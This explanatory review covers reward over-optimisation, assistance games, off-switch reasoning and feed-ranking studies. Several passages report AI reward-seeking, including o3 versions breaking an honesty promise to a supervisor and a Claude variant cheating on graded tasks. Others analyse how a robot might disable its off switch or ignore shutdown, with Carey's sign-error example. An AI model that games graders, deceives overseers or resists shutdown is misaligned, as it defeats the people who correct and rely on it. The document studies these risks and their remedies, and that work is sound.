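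Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which, for example, graders reward one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style that graders reward in its own training documents, the model is following the graders' preference over the users'. The documents need to describe and reverse both preferences because a model that learns only what graders prefer may assume that users prefer the same thing, and follow that preference to please users.

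To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 coding tests. Their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

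In a further test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version broke the promise nearly as often before it read any of the documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. It often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86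 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that training can make a model put a grader's approval above what users and developers want. It is weaker evidence for a single-objective maximiser, which would give no weight to anything else in any situation. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, and the o3 versions had not had the safety training that a released model gets.

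Other results also suggest that the effect depends on the model and the setting. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tests of its conduct elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt stated that its answer would be graded and a grader was plainly visible.

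Adding more human values to a reward model helps less when the chatbot has only learned to satisfy its grader. If a developer adds privacy to the reward, a chatbot that has learned to value privacy will protect it everywhere, but this one may stop protecting it when its answers don't appear to be scored.

### Why reward-seeking spreads

A trait can become more common in training even if the grader doesn't reward it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a simple simulated policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Another trait became more common when it was correlated with quality and rarer when it was correlated with poor quality. The paper uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the trait's covariance with reward divided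 by the average reward.

Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user. These answers get an average reward of 0.6, perhaps because they also tend to be more thorough, and the others get 0.5, so the overall average is 0.53. If one round of training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share of flattering answers rises to 0.3 × 0.6/0.53, or 34%, even if the grader doesn't favour flattery itself. If no answers had been flattering at the start, the share would have stayed at zero.

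Varied training may explain why reward-seeking becomes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model is trained on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works in one of them is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all hundred. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

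If this is right, it undermines a standard remedy. When a model has learned the wrong objective, developers usually add training examples in which the right and wrong objectives lead to different behavior. For instance, an agent that learned to run right because the coin was always on the right can be trained with coins in other places. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts its grader's judgments will also score well on the new examples, so there are no errors for training to correct.

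### Models that lose track of several goals

A model might also pursue things other than a grader's approval too far. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on long simulated tasks whose goals had limits. Some tasks required the model to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. Others required harvesting a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balancing several goals at once.

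The models often managed this for a while, which shows that they could follow the instructions. In some runs they then began to increase one quantity without limit, neglected the rest, and usually didn't recover. Other runs went well until the end.

The behaviour looks like that of a single-objective maximiser, but it may have a different cause. A language model reads the record of its own recent actions, so after increasing a quantity several times in a row, it may just continue the pattern. The tests are from 2025, and models have become much better at long tasks since then, but they still show that a model can understand a request for balance and fail to keep to it. Developers should therefore test long runs as well as single decisions.

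### Capping how far the model moves

The simplest limit on optimisation is to stop training early. A common alternative is to penalise divergence from the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective for training a chatbot from human feedback:

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model.

The chatbot keeps changing only while an extra nat of divergence adds more than λ points of reward. Gans's example of a chatbot with three possible answers uses the best policy under this objective.

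Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than early stopping. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning diverges much further than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a limit on divergence that is safe for one may be wrong for the other.

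A divergence budget prevents whatever further improvement a better proxy would have allowed. It also has a weakness that the gold curves don't show. KL divergence is an average over all answers, so a small budget can permit a large increase in the frequency of a rare one. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain harmful answer once in a million times, and the proxy mistakenly assigns that answer an enormous score. With a budget of 0.69 nats, training could raise the answer's frequency to about 7%.

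Quantilisation limits the probability of each answer separately. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that ranks its options by score and then picks at random from the top fraction q, as weighted by a starting policy known to be fairly safe. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting policy. With q = 0.5, an answer that the starting policy gives once in a million times can appear at most twice in a million, however high its score. This setting also keeps the KL divergence from the starting policy to at most 0.69 nats.

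Gans's chatbot initially gives answers A and B 49% of the time each and answer C 2% of the time. C has the highest reward but is usually unacceptable. For q = 0.5, the top half of the answers by reward consists of all the C answers and most of the A answers. The quantiliser gives A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time, which raises the share of acceptable answers from 74% to 88%. With q = 0.02, it always gives C. The designer still has to choose q well, because the guarantee limits how much the risk can grow but doesn't ensure that the results improve.

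Best-of-n sampling, a close relative of quantilising, provides some evidence on this. Picking the best of n answers can't make any answer more than n times as likely, yet Gao and colleagues found that the gold score still fell when n was large. The guarantee also weakens quickly for agents that take many steps. An agent that quantilises each of 10 steps with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of actions 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this, but then the starting policy has to produce whole plans worth choosing. A quantiliser is unlikely to find an excellent plan that its starting policy would almost never produce.

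### Discounting rewards that are uncertain

Another approach is to let the system optimise freely where its reward estimates are reliable and hold back where they are not. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where μ is the action's average estimated value, σₘ measures how much several value estimates disagree, and σₕ measures how much human raters disagree. The other letters are weights that the designer chooses. If the whole uncertainty term is 4, an action with an estimated value of 10 scores 2, so it loses to a well-understood action worth 5.

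In a 10 × 10 grid with three "traps" that give reward but aren't the real goal, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 attempts. The cautious agent visited them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. Its average reward was 1.23, against 166 for the standard agent, mostly because it gave up the trap reward, as intended. But reaching the real goal was worth 10, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the cautious agent rarely got there.

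This is weak evidence for the method, because the raters were simulated and the paper also reports 141 and 10 trap visits for what appears to be the same comparison. The formula is also flawed. Dividing a negative score by more than 1 brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty makes a bad option look better. The booking assistant's scores are all negative. Suppose it gives the overnight flight −6 and the daytime flight −7, and its weight for overnight travel could be anywhere from −5 to +5, a standard deviation of about 2.9. Dividing −6 by 1 + 2.9 gives about −1.5, so the overnight flight looks even better. Subtracting 2.9 instead gives −8.9, below the daytime flight's −7, so the assistant correctly books the daytime flight. Singha rejects subtraction because it can make learning unstable, but it is the safer rule here.

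Comparing several reward models has a better record with language models. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that ensembles and pessimistic scoring can reduce over-optimisation. The title of one cited study, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Some over-optimisation is likely to remain because models trained on the same labels can share mistakes. If none of the labellers noticed a dangerous dose, the reward models may all give the answer similarly high scores, and the discount will be close to zero.

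### Repairing the proxy where it fails

The limits so far leave the proxy as it is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a way to correct it with relatively few comparisons. A designer writes a rough reward function and supplies a reference policy that behaves acceptably, though not necessarily well. The software then repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward function.
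2. Show a person pairs of behaviours, one from this agent and one from the reference policy, and ask which is better.
3. Fit a correction to the reward function that accounts for the answers.
4. Add the correction and train again.

For example, a designer might reward self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, and the trained cars might keep that average high by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. A person who compares this with ordinary driving will prefer ordinary driving. The software could fit that choice by raising the score of ordinary driving or lowering the score of blocking ramps. It favours lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for some behaviour. It also avoids changing scores where the original reward function already matched the person's preferences.

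The method needs few comparisons because they cover behaviour that optimisation has produced. In Gans's example, few comparisons of the initial answers would involve answer C, but after strong optimisation a handful would be enough to expose the problem. The method also avoids much of the burden in the theorem by Marklund and colleagues, because the designer can wait to see which outcomes the agent reaches.

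On several simulated tasks known for reward hacking, including traffic control, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward function from scratch, and used substantially fewer comparisons. Software answered the comparisons using a known true reward, so the tests don't show whether people would notice the faults when comparing two long, complicated behaviours. The agent also has to misbehave before anyone can correct it, which is acceptable in a traffic simulator but not if its first mistake is serious and happens in the real world.

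### Stopping a surplus from buying neglect

When an objective has several parts, the rule for combining them can limit the damage. With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one part can always make up for a loss in another. Zhou and colleagues would instead treat requirements such as privacy and legality as constraints, which no gain in speed or style can outweigh.

There are also milder alternatives to a sum. Suppose that an assistant plans someone's week and scores it on work and rest:

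| Rule | Plan A: 10 units of work, 0 of rest | Plan B: 5 units of work, 4 of rest | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add them | 10 | 9 | A |
| Add ln(1 + x) for each | 2.40 | 3.40 | B |
| Add them, counting at most 4 of each | 4 | 8 | B |
| Take the smaller | 0 | 4 | B |

The logarithm makes the score concave, so each extra unit counts for less than the one before. Neglecting rest therefore requires a larger gain in work, but it can still raise the score. Starting from plan B, the assistant could still remove all rest if that raised work from 5 units to more than 29. A cap prevents this because work beyond 4 units adds nothing, but it also discards gains that the person may want. Taking the smaller score would give up any amount of work for a little more rest whenever rest has the lower score.

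Caps have another problem when an agent can't control results exactly. After reaching its targets, the agent can still raise its expected score by making it more certain that they are met, as in Armstrong's example of an AI that must build 15 widgets. BioBlue also suggests that a language model given bounded goals in its instructions may not respect the bounds.

Constraints avoid trade-offs only when the system recognises that they apply. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that this depends on context, because a question about someone's illness may be harmless in one conversation and a breach of privacy in another. Their paper proposes a design but doesn't report a test of it.

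None of these rules protects anything missing from the list. In the example with four goods, the robot's score was a sum of logarithms, and maximising it still drove both omitted goods to zero.

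## Helping someone with an incomplete objective

People often help each other even when their instructions leave most things out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare reward functions to contracts. Someone might agree to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, but law and custom supply the missing terms. Economists have accepted for decades that complete contracts are usually impossible, and study how to write good incomplete ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI designers should do the same, because gaps in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

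One way to handle an incomplete objective is to build AI that fills the gaps using shared norms, as people do. Another is to start with a partial objective and revise it as more information arrives, which works only if the machine allows the revision.

### How far narrow learning might go

Christiano defines narrow learning as learning the subgoals a person is already pursuing, and argues that it can achieve a great deal. Many of those subgoals concern staying in charge, such as keeping effective control of AI systems, gaining resources, and better understanding the world and one's own wishes. A system that learned these subgoals could use all its ingenuity to pursue them. For example, it could build up someone's savings and keep them accessible without knowing whether the person will retire early or found a school. It wouldn't have to settle questions on which people's intuitions conflict,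 and it could keep consulting its users as circumstances changed.

Narrow learning could also help people deliberate. Overlooking a fact or making a mistake in reasoning gets in the way of what someone is trying to do at that moment, so a system can correct the error without knowing the person's ultimate values. A designer might then define what is valuable as whatever the person would endorse after a long deliberation with such errors corrected.

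Christiano's last argument, about bootstrapping, is that people with capable assistants can form and carry out much more sophisticated plans than they could alone. If so, help with short-term goals may be all they need from the machine.

The main objection is that an agent that maximises a narrow reward still gains from having more resources and from not being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as a reason why a machine might disable its own off switch. Rohin Shah points out that the machine might disable the software that updates its reward for the same reason.

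This incentive is stronger the further ahead the agent plans. Suppose a calendar assistant books ten meetings a day, and there is a 1% chance each morning that someone switches it off for good. If its objective counts only today's meetings, disabling the switch gains it 0.1 meetings on average. If it counts the next 1,000 days, disabling the switch raises the expected total from about 990 meetings to 10,000. The objection therefore assumes an agent that plans far ahead, can interfere with its overseers, and gives no weight to their control in its current reward estimate.

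Christiano denies the last of these assumptions, since keeping people in control is one of the things the system is supposed to learn. But a learned measure of control is a proxy, and a capable system may find ways to satisfy it that people wouldn't accept. If the system counts users as in control whenever they approve its requests, it can score well by wording the requests misleadingly. Christiano acknowledges that the system would need a robust concept of meaningful control, and that researchers don't yet understand well how narrow learning relates to the larger problem.

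A narrow objective may be enough, but it has to include people's ability to correct the system. A designer can try to teach this as a separate value, or set up the system's task so that accepting correction is usually the best way to do it.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model of this kind, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot, and the following parts:

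- a set of states of the world, which both players observe
- a set of actions for each player, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another when they act
- hidden parameters θ, which describe what the person wants and which only the person knows
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state and aᴴ and aᴿ are the two players' actions
- a starting distribution over states and over θ, which both players know
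- a discount factor γ

The person and the robot receive the same reward at every step. The robot always aims to maximise what the person values, and only its estimate of θ changes. This differs from copying the person's reward function. If a robot sees its owner reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for the owner rather than to want coffee itself.

The robot gains from watching because the person's actions are evidence about θ, and it gains from asking for the same reason. The person also gains from teaching, even at some cost. In an example from the paper, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot, which starts out thinking that every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples:

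| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

Making one of each sacrifices 0.02 but gains 4.1, because it shows the robot that the person cares about both. Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as though nobody were learning from them, so it doesn't account for choices meant to teach the robot. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots learned better from simulated people who chose instructive routes than from those who took the best route.

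Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that once the person stops taking part and the robot can learn nothing more, the robot's best policy is to maximise the reward function given by its average estimate of θ. It then behaves like a machine with a fixed objective.

### When asking is worth the trouble

Suppose a machine has a guess about what someone wants. Acting on the guess is worth +10 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong. Asking costs 1 and always reveals the right action, so it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the machine's confidence in its guess is p, acting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p):

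| Confidence in the guess | Expected value of acting | Value of asking | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1 | 9 | Ask |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | Ask |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9 | Act |

The machine should stop asking when its confidence passes about 96.7%. This is sensible if the confidence is accurate, since people don't want to answer questions with obvious answers. But suppose the machine reports 98% confidence when guesses like this one are right only 70% of the time. Acting then appears to be worth 9.4 points but is really worth 1, so the machine acts without asking, and the person loses an average of 8 points each time compared with asking.

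Higher stakes give some protection. If the loss from a wrong action were 2,000 instead of 20, the machine would have to be more than 99.95% confident to act without asking. But this only helps if the machine can detect that the stakes are high, and an objective that is narrow in content may leave out what is at stake.

### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

The off-switch game applies the same reasoning to correction. A robot can take an action immediately, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. The person knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. If the robot waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching it off is worth 0.

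A rational person allows the action only when U is at least 0. Waiting therefore gets the robot U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is never worse than acting or shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Russell. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it is worth 10 on average. Proposing it is worth 18, because Alice can decline if she dislikes the hotel, which avoids a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

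People also make mistakes, and a robot that takes this into account has less reason to wait. If its belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s is the average increase in the probability that the person allows the action when U rises by one point, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement favour waiting, while a strong prior opinion and frequent overruling count against it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

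A robot that is less sure than its evidence justifies makes worse choices, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The robot's confidence needs to be accurate, which is much harder to achieve than low confidence.

### An assistant that works out what to build

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn or do. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is rational. Even so, earlier experiments typically involved about ten possible goals.

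*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a version of the building game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Both can place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses a point for each incorrect one. Some jobs, such as digging a foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while final decorations require a lot.

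PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. The shared reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest signal was that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building.

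Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. The software then uses those predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go, and trains the network on the results. They tested the assistants on new houses with a simulated person:

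| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistants' performance depended heavily on the human model used to train them. Assistants did worst when trained with models that treated people as nearly optimal. Those models predicted real players badly and finished almost the whole house in five minutes, while real players had built 42% of it by then. The most useful models combined imitation of real players with some planning, and learned from only 18 recorded games by five people.

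Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such experts. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the rest itself.

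This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while it is still unsure what someone wants, and that large assistance games are now tractable. It is weaker evidence about safety. Any house a player might want is some arrangement of blocks, so the true goal was always among the possibilities the assistant could represent. The assistant also could not affect anything outside the grid.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the chatbot completed the user's task. A chatbot would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. But the judge would be a proxy, so over-optimisation could return.

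### What happens once the machine is sure

The best-known criticism of assistance games is "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Russell's group at Berkeley. A machine that defers because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. If it expects to reach that point, it may also have a reason to resist now. In the example where asking is worth 9, suppose the machine could disable its off switch and learn the right action just as reliably by reading the person's old messages, at a loss of 0.5. It wouldn't ask, because this option would be worth 9.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their game leaves out this possibility, since the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information.

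Defenders of assistance games reply that this is harmless if the machine has learned the truth. If it knows what the person wants and is better at achieving it, switching it off would be a mistake by the person's own standards. That is correct, but the machine can learn the truth only if the true reward function is among its hypotheses. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, so it may take advice about the colour, but nothing people say will stop it from making paperclips.

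The booking assistant is a smaller example of the same thing. If it treats its weight for overnight travel as uncertain, anywhere from −5 to +5, it calculates that asking before it books the cheap overnight flight would improve the result by 0.8 points on average, which is worth $80 to the traveller. If the designer never included overnight flights as a feature, the assistant calculates that asking would not improve the result and books the flight with complete confidence.

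*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make a robot ignore an instruction to shut down. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 point or a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value the risky path has. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot score the bad outcome as +54. It then prefers the risky path whatever the person says, and it ignores an instruction to shut down along the way because it expects more from continuing than the 0 points it would get for shutting down. The robot is faulty and the risky path is bad 5% of the time, which lowers the person's expected score by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 points, no instructions can make that expected score positive.

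The mathematics of the off-switch game is still correct here, but its assumptions no longer hold. Carey argues that this defeats the purpose of a shutdown button, which is to work after other safeguards have failed. A button that works only when the designers made no serious mistake elsewhere adds little protection.

People's answers can also be misleading. In one version of Neth's hotel example, Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice lies between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40, and proposing it is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, proposing is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer as long as it could ignore a "no", and Neth emphasises this difference between wanting information from someone and letting them decide.

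*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement about whether a machine should overrule people in such cases. It clearly should overrule a toddler. For Neth, the answer depends on the machine's prior beliefs about what people want. Those beliefs are presumably as hard to specify as a reward function, and the off-switch game was supposed to make that task unnecessary.

One response is to give the machine a much wider range of hypotheses, perhaps every reward function that a computer program could express. Carey replies that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real systems will use shortcuts that may contain mistakes. A wider range also doesn't protect the machine from a wrong model of the human, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour can fit any reward function under some model of the human.

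A more modest defence is that machines may remain uncertain for a long time, and that researchers could improve the models of humans as the machines improve. This seems plausible for assistants that book flights or build houses, but it is less reassuring for a machine that can act irreversibly before anyone notices a bad assumption. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an assistance-game agent can be relied on to shut down when needed. Two of these conditions are that the agent knows everything the person has observed and that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily. Both are difficult to guarantee outside a simple game.

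It is safer if shutdown doesn't depend on what the robot has learned. Carey suggests a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that carries out shutdown commands even if the rest of the system is faulty. In the example with two paths, this raises the person's expected result to 0.9 points. But the module only helps if the robot can't or won't avoid it. If the robot can take a route where the person has no chance to stop it, the faulty version does so. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't fix this reliably. A large reward makes it shut down when nothing is wrong, and with a reward that makes it exactly indifferent, trivial advantages or disadvantages determine whether it keeps the button.

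*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the agent separate safety rewards that take priority over its task reward, so no amount of success at the task can make up for resisting shutdown. The paper also proves that maximising a single reward function can't satisfy all five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment it considers. Using separate safety rewards doesn't rely on the machine being uncertain about what people want, but it does require the designers to specify those rewards correctly. That is still a much smaller job than specifying everything a person cares about.

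### Helping without guessing what someone wants

A machine can also help someone without inferring a reward function at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much the person's actions affect what happens later. At each step, it measures the average of

log [P(future state | current state, person's action) / P(future state | current state)].

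This is the mutual information between the person's action and the future. The assistant maximises a discounted sum of these values, so it also has a reason to create situations where the person will have more influence later.

Suppose someone in a room is equally likely to try each of four doors. If boxes block two of them, those two attempts leave the person where they are, and empowerment over the next step is 1.5 bits. Moving the boxes raises it to 2 bits. The assistant can work this out without knowing which door the person prefers.

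The method trains a neural network to recognise which future states tend to follow from which actions, making it practical in more complex environments than earlier versions. It outperformed earlier methods in simulated grids full of obstacles and also worked in the cooking game Overcooked. The paper proves that greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and can eventually reach any state, that the calculation extends far enough into the future, and that the average is taken over rewards spread evenly across all states.

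People want some outcomes more than others. Someone who wants to be in one room gains little from being able to reach a thousand. The empowerment measure also depends on the person's actual behaviour, so someone who always chooses the same door scores zero at that moment, whether or not the boxes are there. An assistant could therefore score better by leading people into situations where they vary their choices than by helping them do what they always do.

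Some people also want fewer options. An assistant that tries to keep every option open would not help a party guest who hopes the host will move the bowl of chips, or someone who asks a bank to block payments to gambling sites.

The objective also leaves out everyone except the user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves the manager's colleagues with less control over their own work. To measure this, they trained assistants to empower one simulated user in small grid worlds and calculated what happened to a bystander:

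bystander's loss = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant.

The reference assistant could, for example, act at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the set-up. These figures don't show how often this would happen in an office, because Yang and colleagues designed the worlds to bring out the problem, and their simulated people never adapted to the assistant. But the rate changed greatly with the assistant's objective even with the same layout, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. A designer could give the bystander's empowerment some weight in the objective, but would then have to decide how much the colleagues' freedom counts against the manager's.

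## Checking a system in use for an objective that is too narrow

Designers can't list everything their system will affect, so whoever runs it has to keep looking for what the objective leaves out after release. The data a company has most of is often the measure it trained the system to increase, such as clicks, replies or ratings. A rise in that measure doesn't show whether the system is neglecting something else, so the company has to compare the results with other evidence of what people want.

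### Comparing a feed with what its users want

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in social media feeds. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this feed with a chronological one, which lists the latest tweets from the accounts a person follows. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, meaning they committed to them in advance.

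The 806 participants were US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed. They used Twitter's API to request the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

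| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

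By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, but by users' own account the ranking barely improved the tweets overall and made the political ones worse. The ranked tweets also left readers both happier and angrier. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness but less anger, since a pleasant site should keep its users.

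The study compared both feeds for the same people at the same time, so differences between users or in the day's news can't explain these results. This is good evidence that the ranking changed which tweets people saw first. The study can't show lasting effects, because participants rated each tweet right after reading it. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, since the ranked feed influences which accounts people follow.

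Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the participants' answers. They scored each person's tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten out of about twenty. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the other.

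So stated preferences can also produce an objective that is narrow in content. People answered about one tweet at a time, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to keep hearing from people they disagree with. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without the extra exposure to the reader's own side. A real platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so it might do better.

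### Why replies can mislead a ranking algorithm

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users reported their values using the list of 19 that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used for value-weighted feeds. A browser extension collected each person's ranked feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model rated each post for the values it expressed.

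Epstein and colleagues then calculated correlations between rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The values people held correlated at 0.30 with the values most common among the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm tended to promote from those accounts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

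Participants hadn't noticed the full extent of this. Their guesses about which values the algorithm promoted had a small positive correlation with their own values. Surveying people only on whether their feed reflected their values would therefore have missed much of the problem.

To look for a cause, Epstein and colleagues compared people's values with the posts they reacted to over the next 24 hours:

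| Action | Correlation for Democrats | Correlation for Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they may often have replied to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of these actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other action counted the same as a like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total score. An algorithm with these weights would show people more posts like the ones they argued with.

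This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. The analysis covered 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% of those actions were replies, the result for replies depends on about 65 replies. The algorithm may also have promoted posts for some other reason, such as their topic, that correlates with certain values. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

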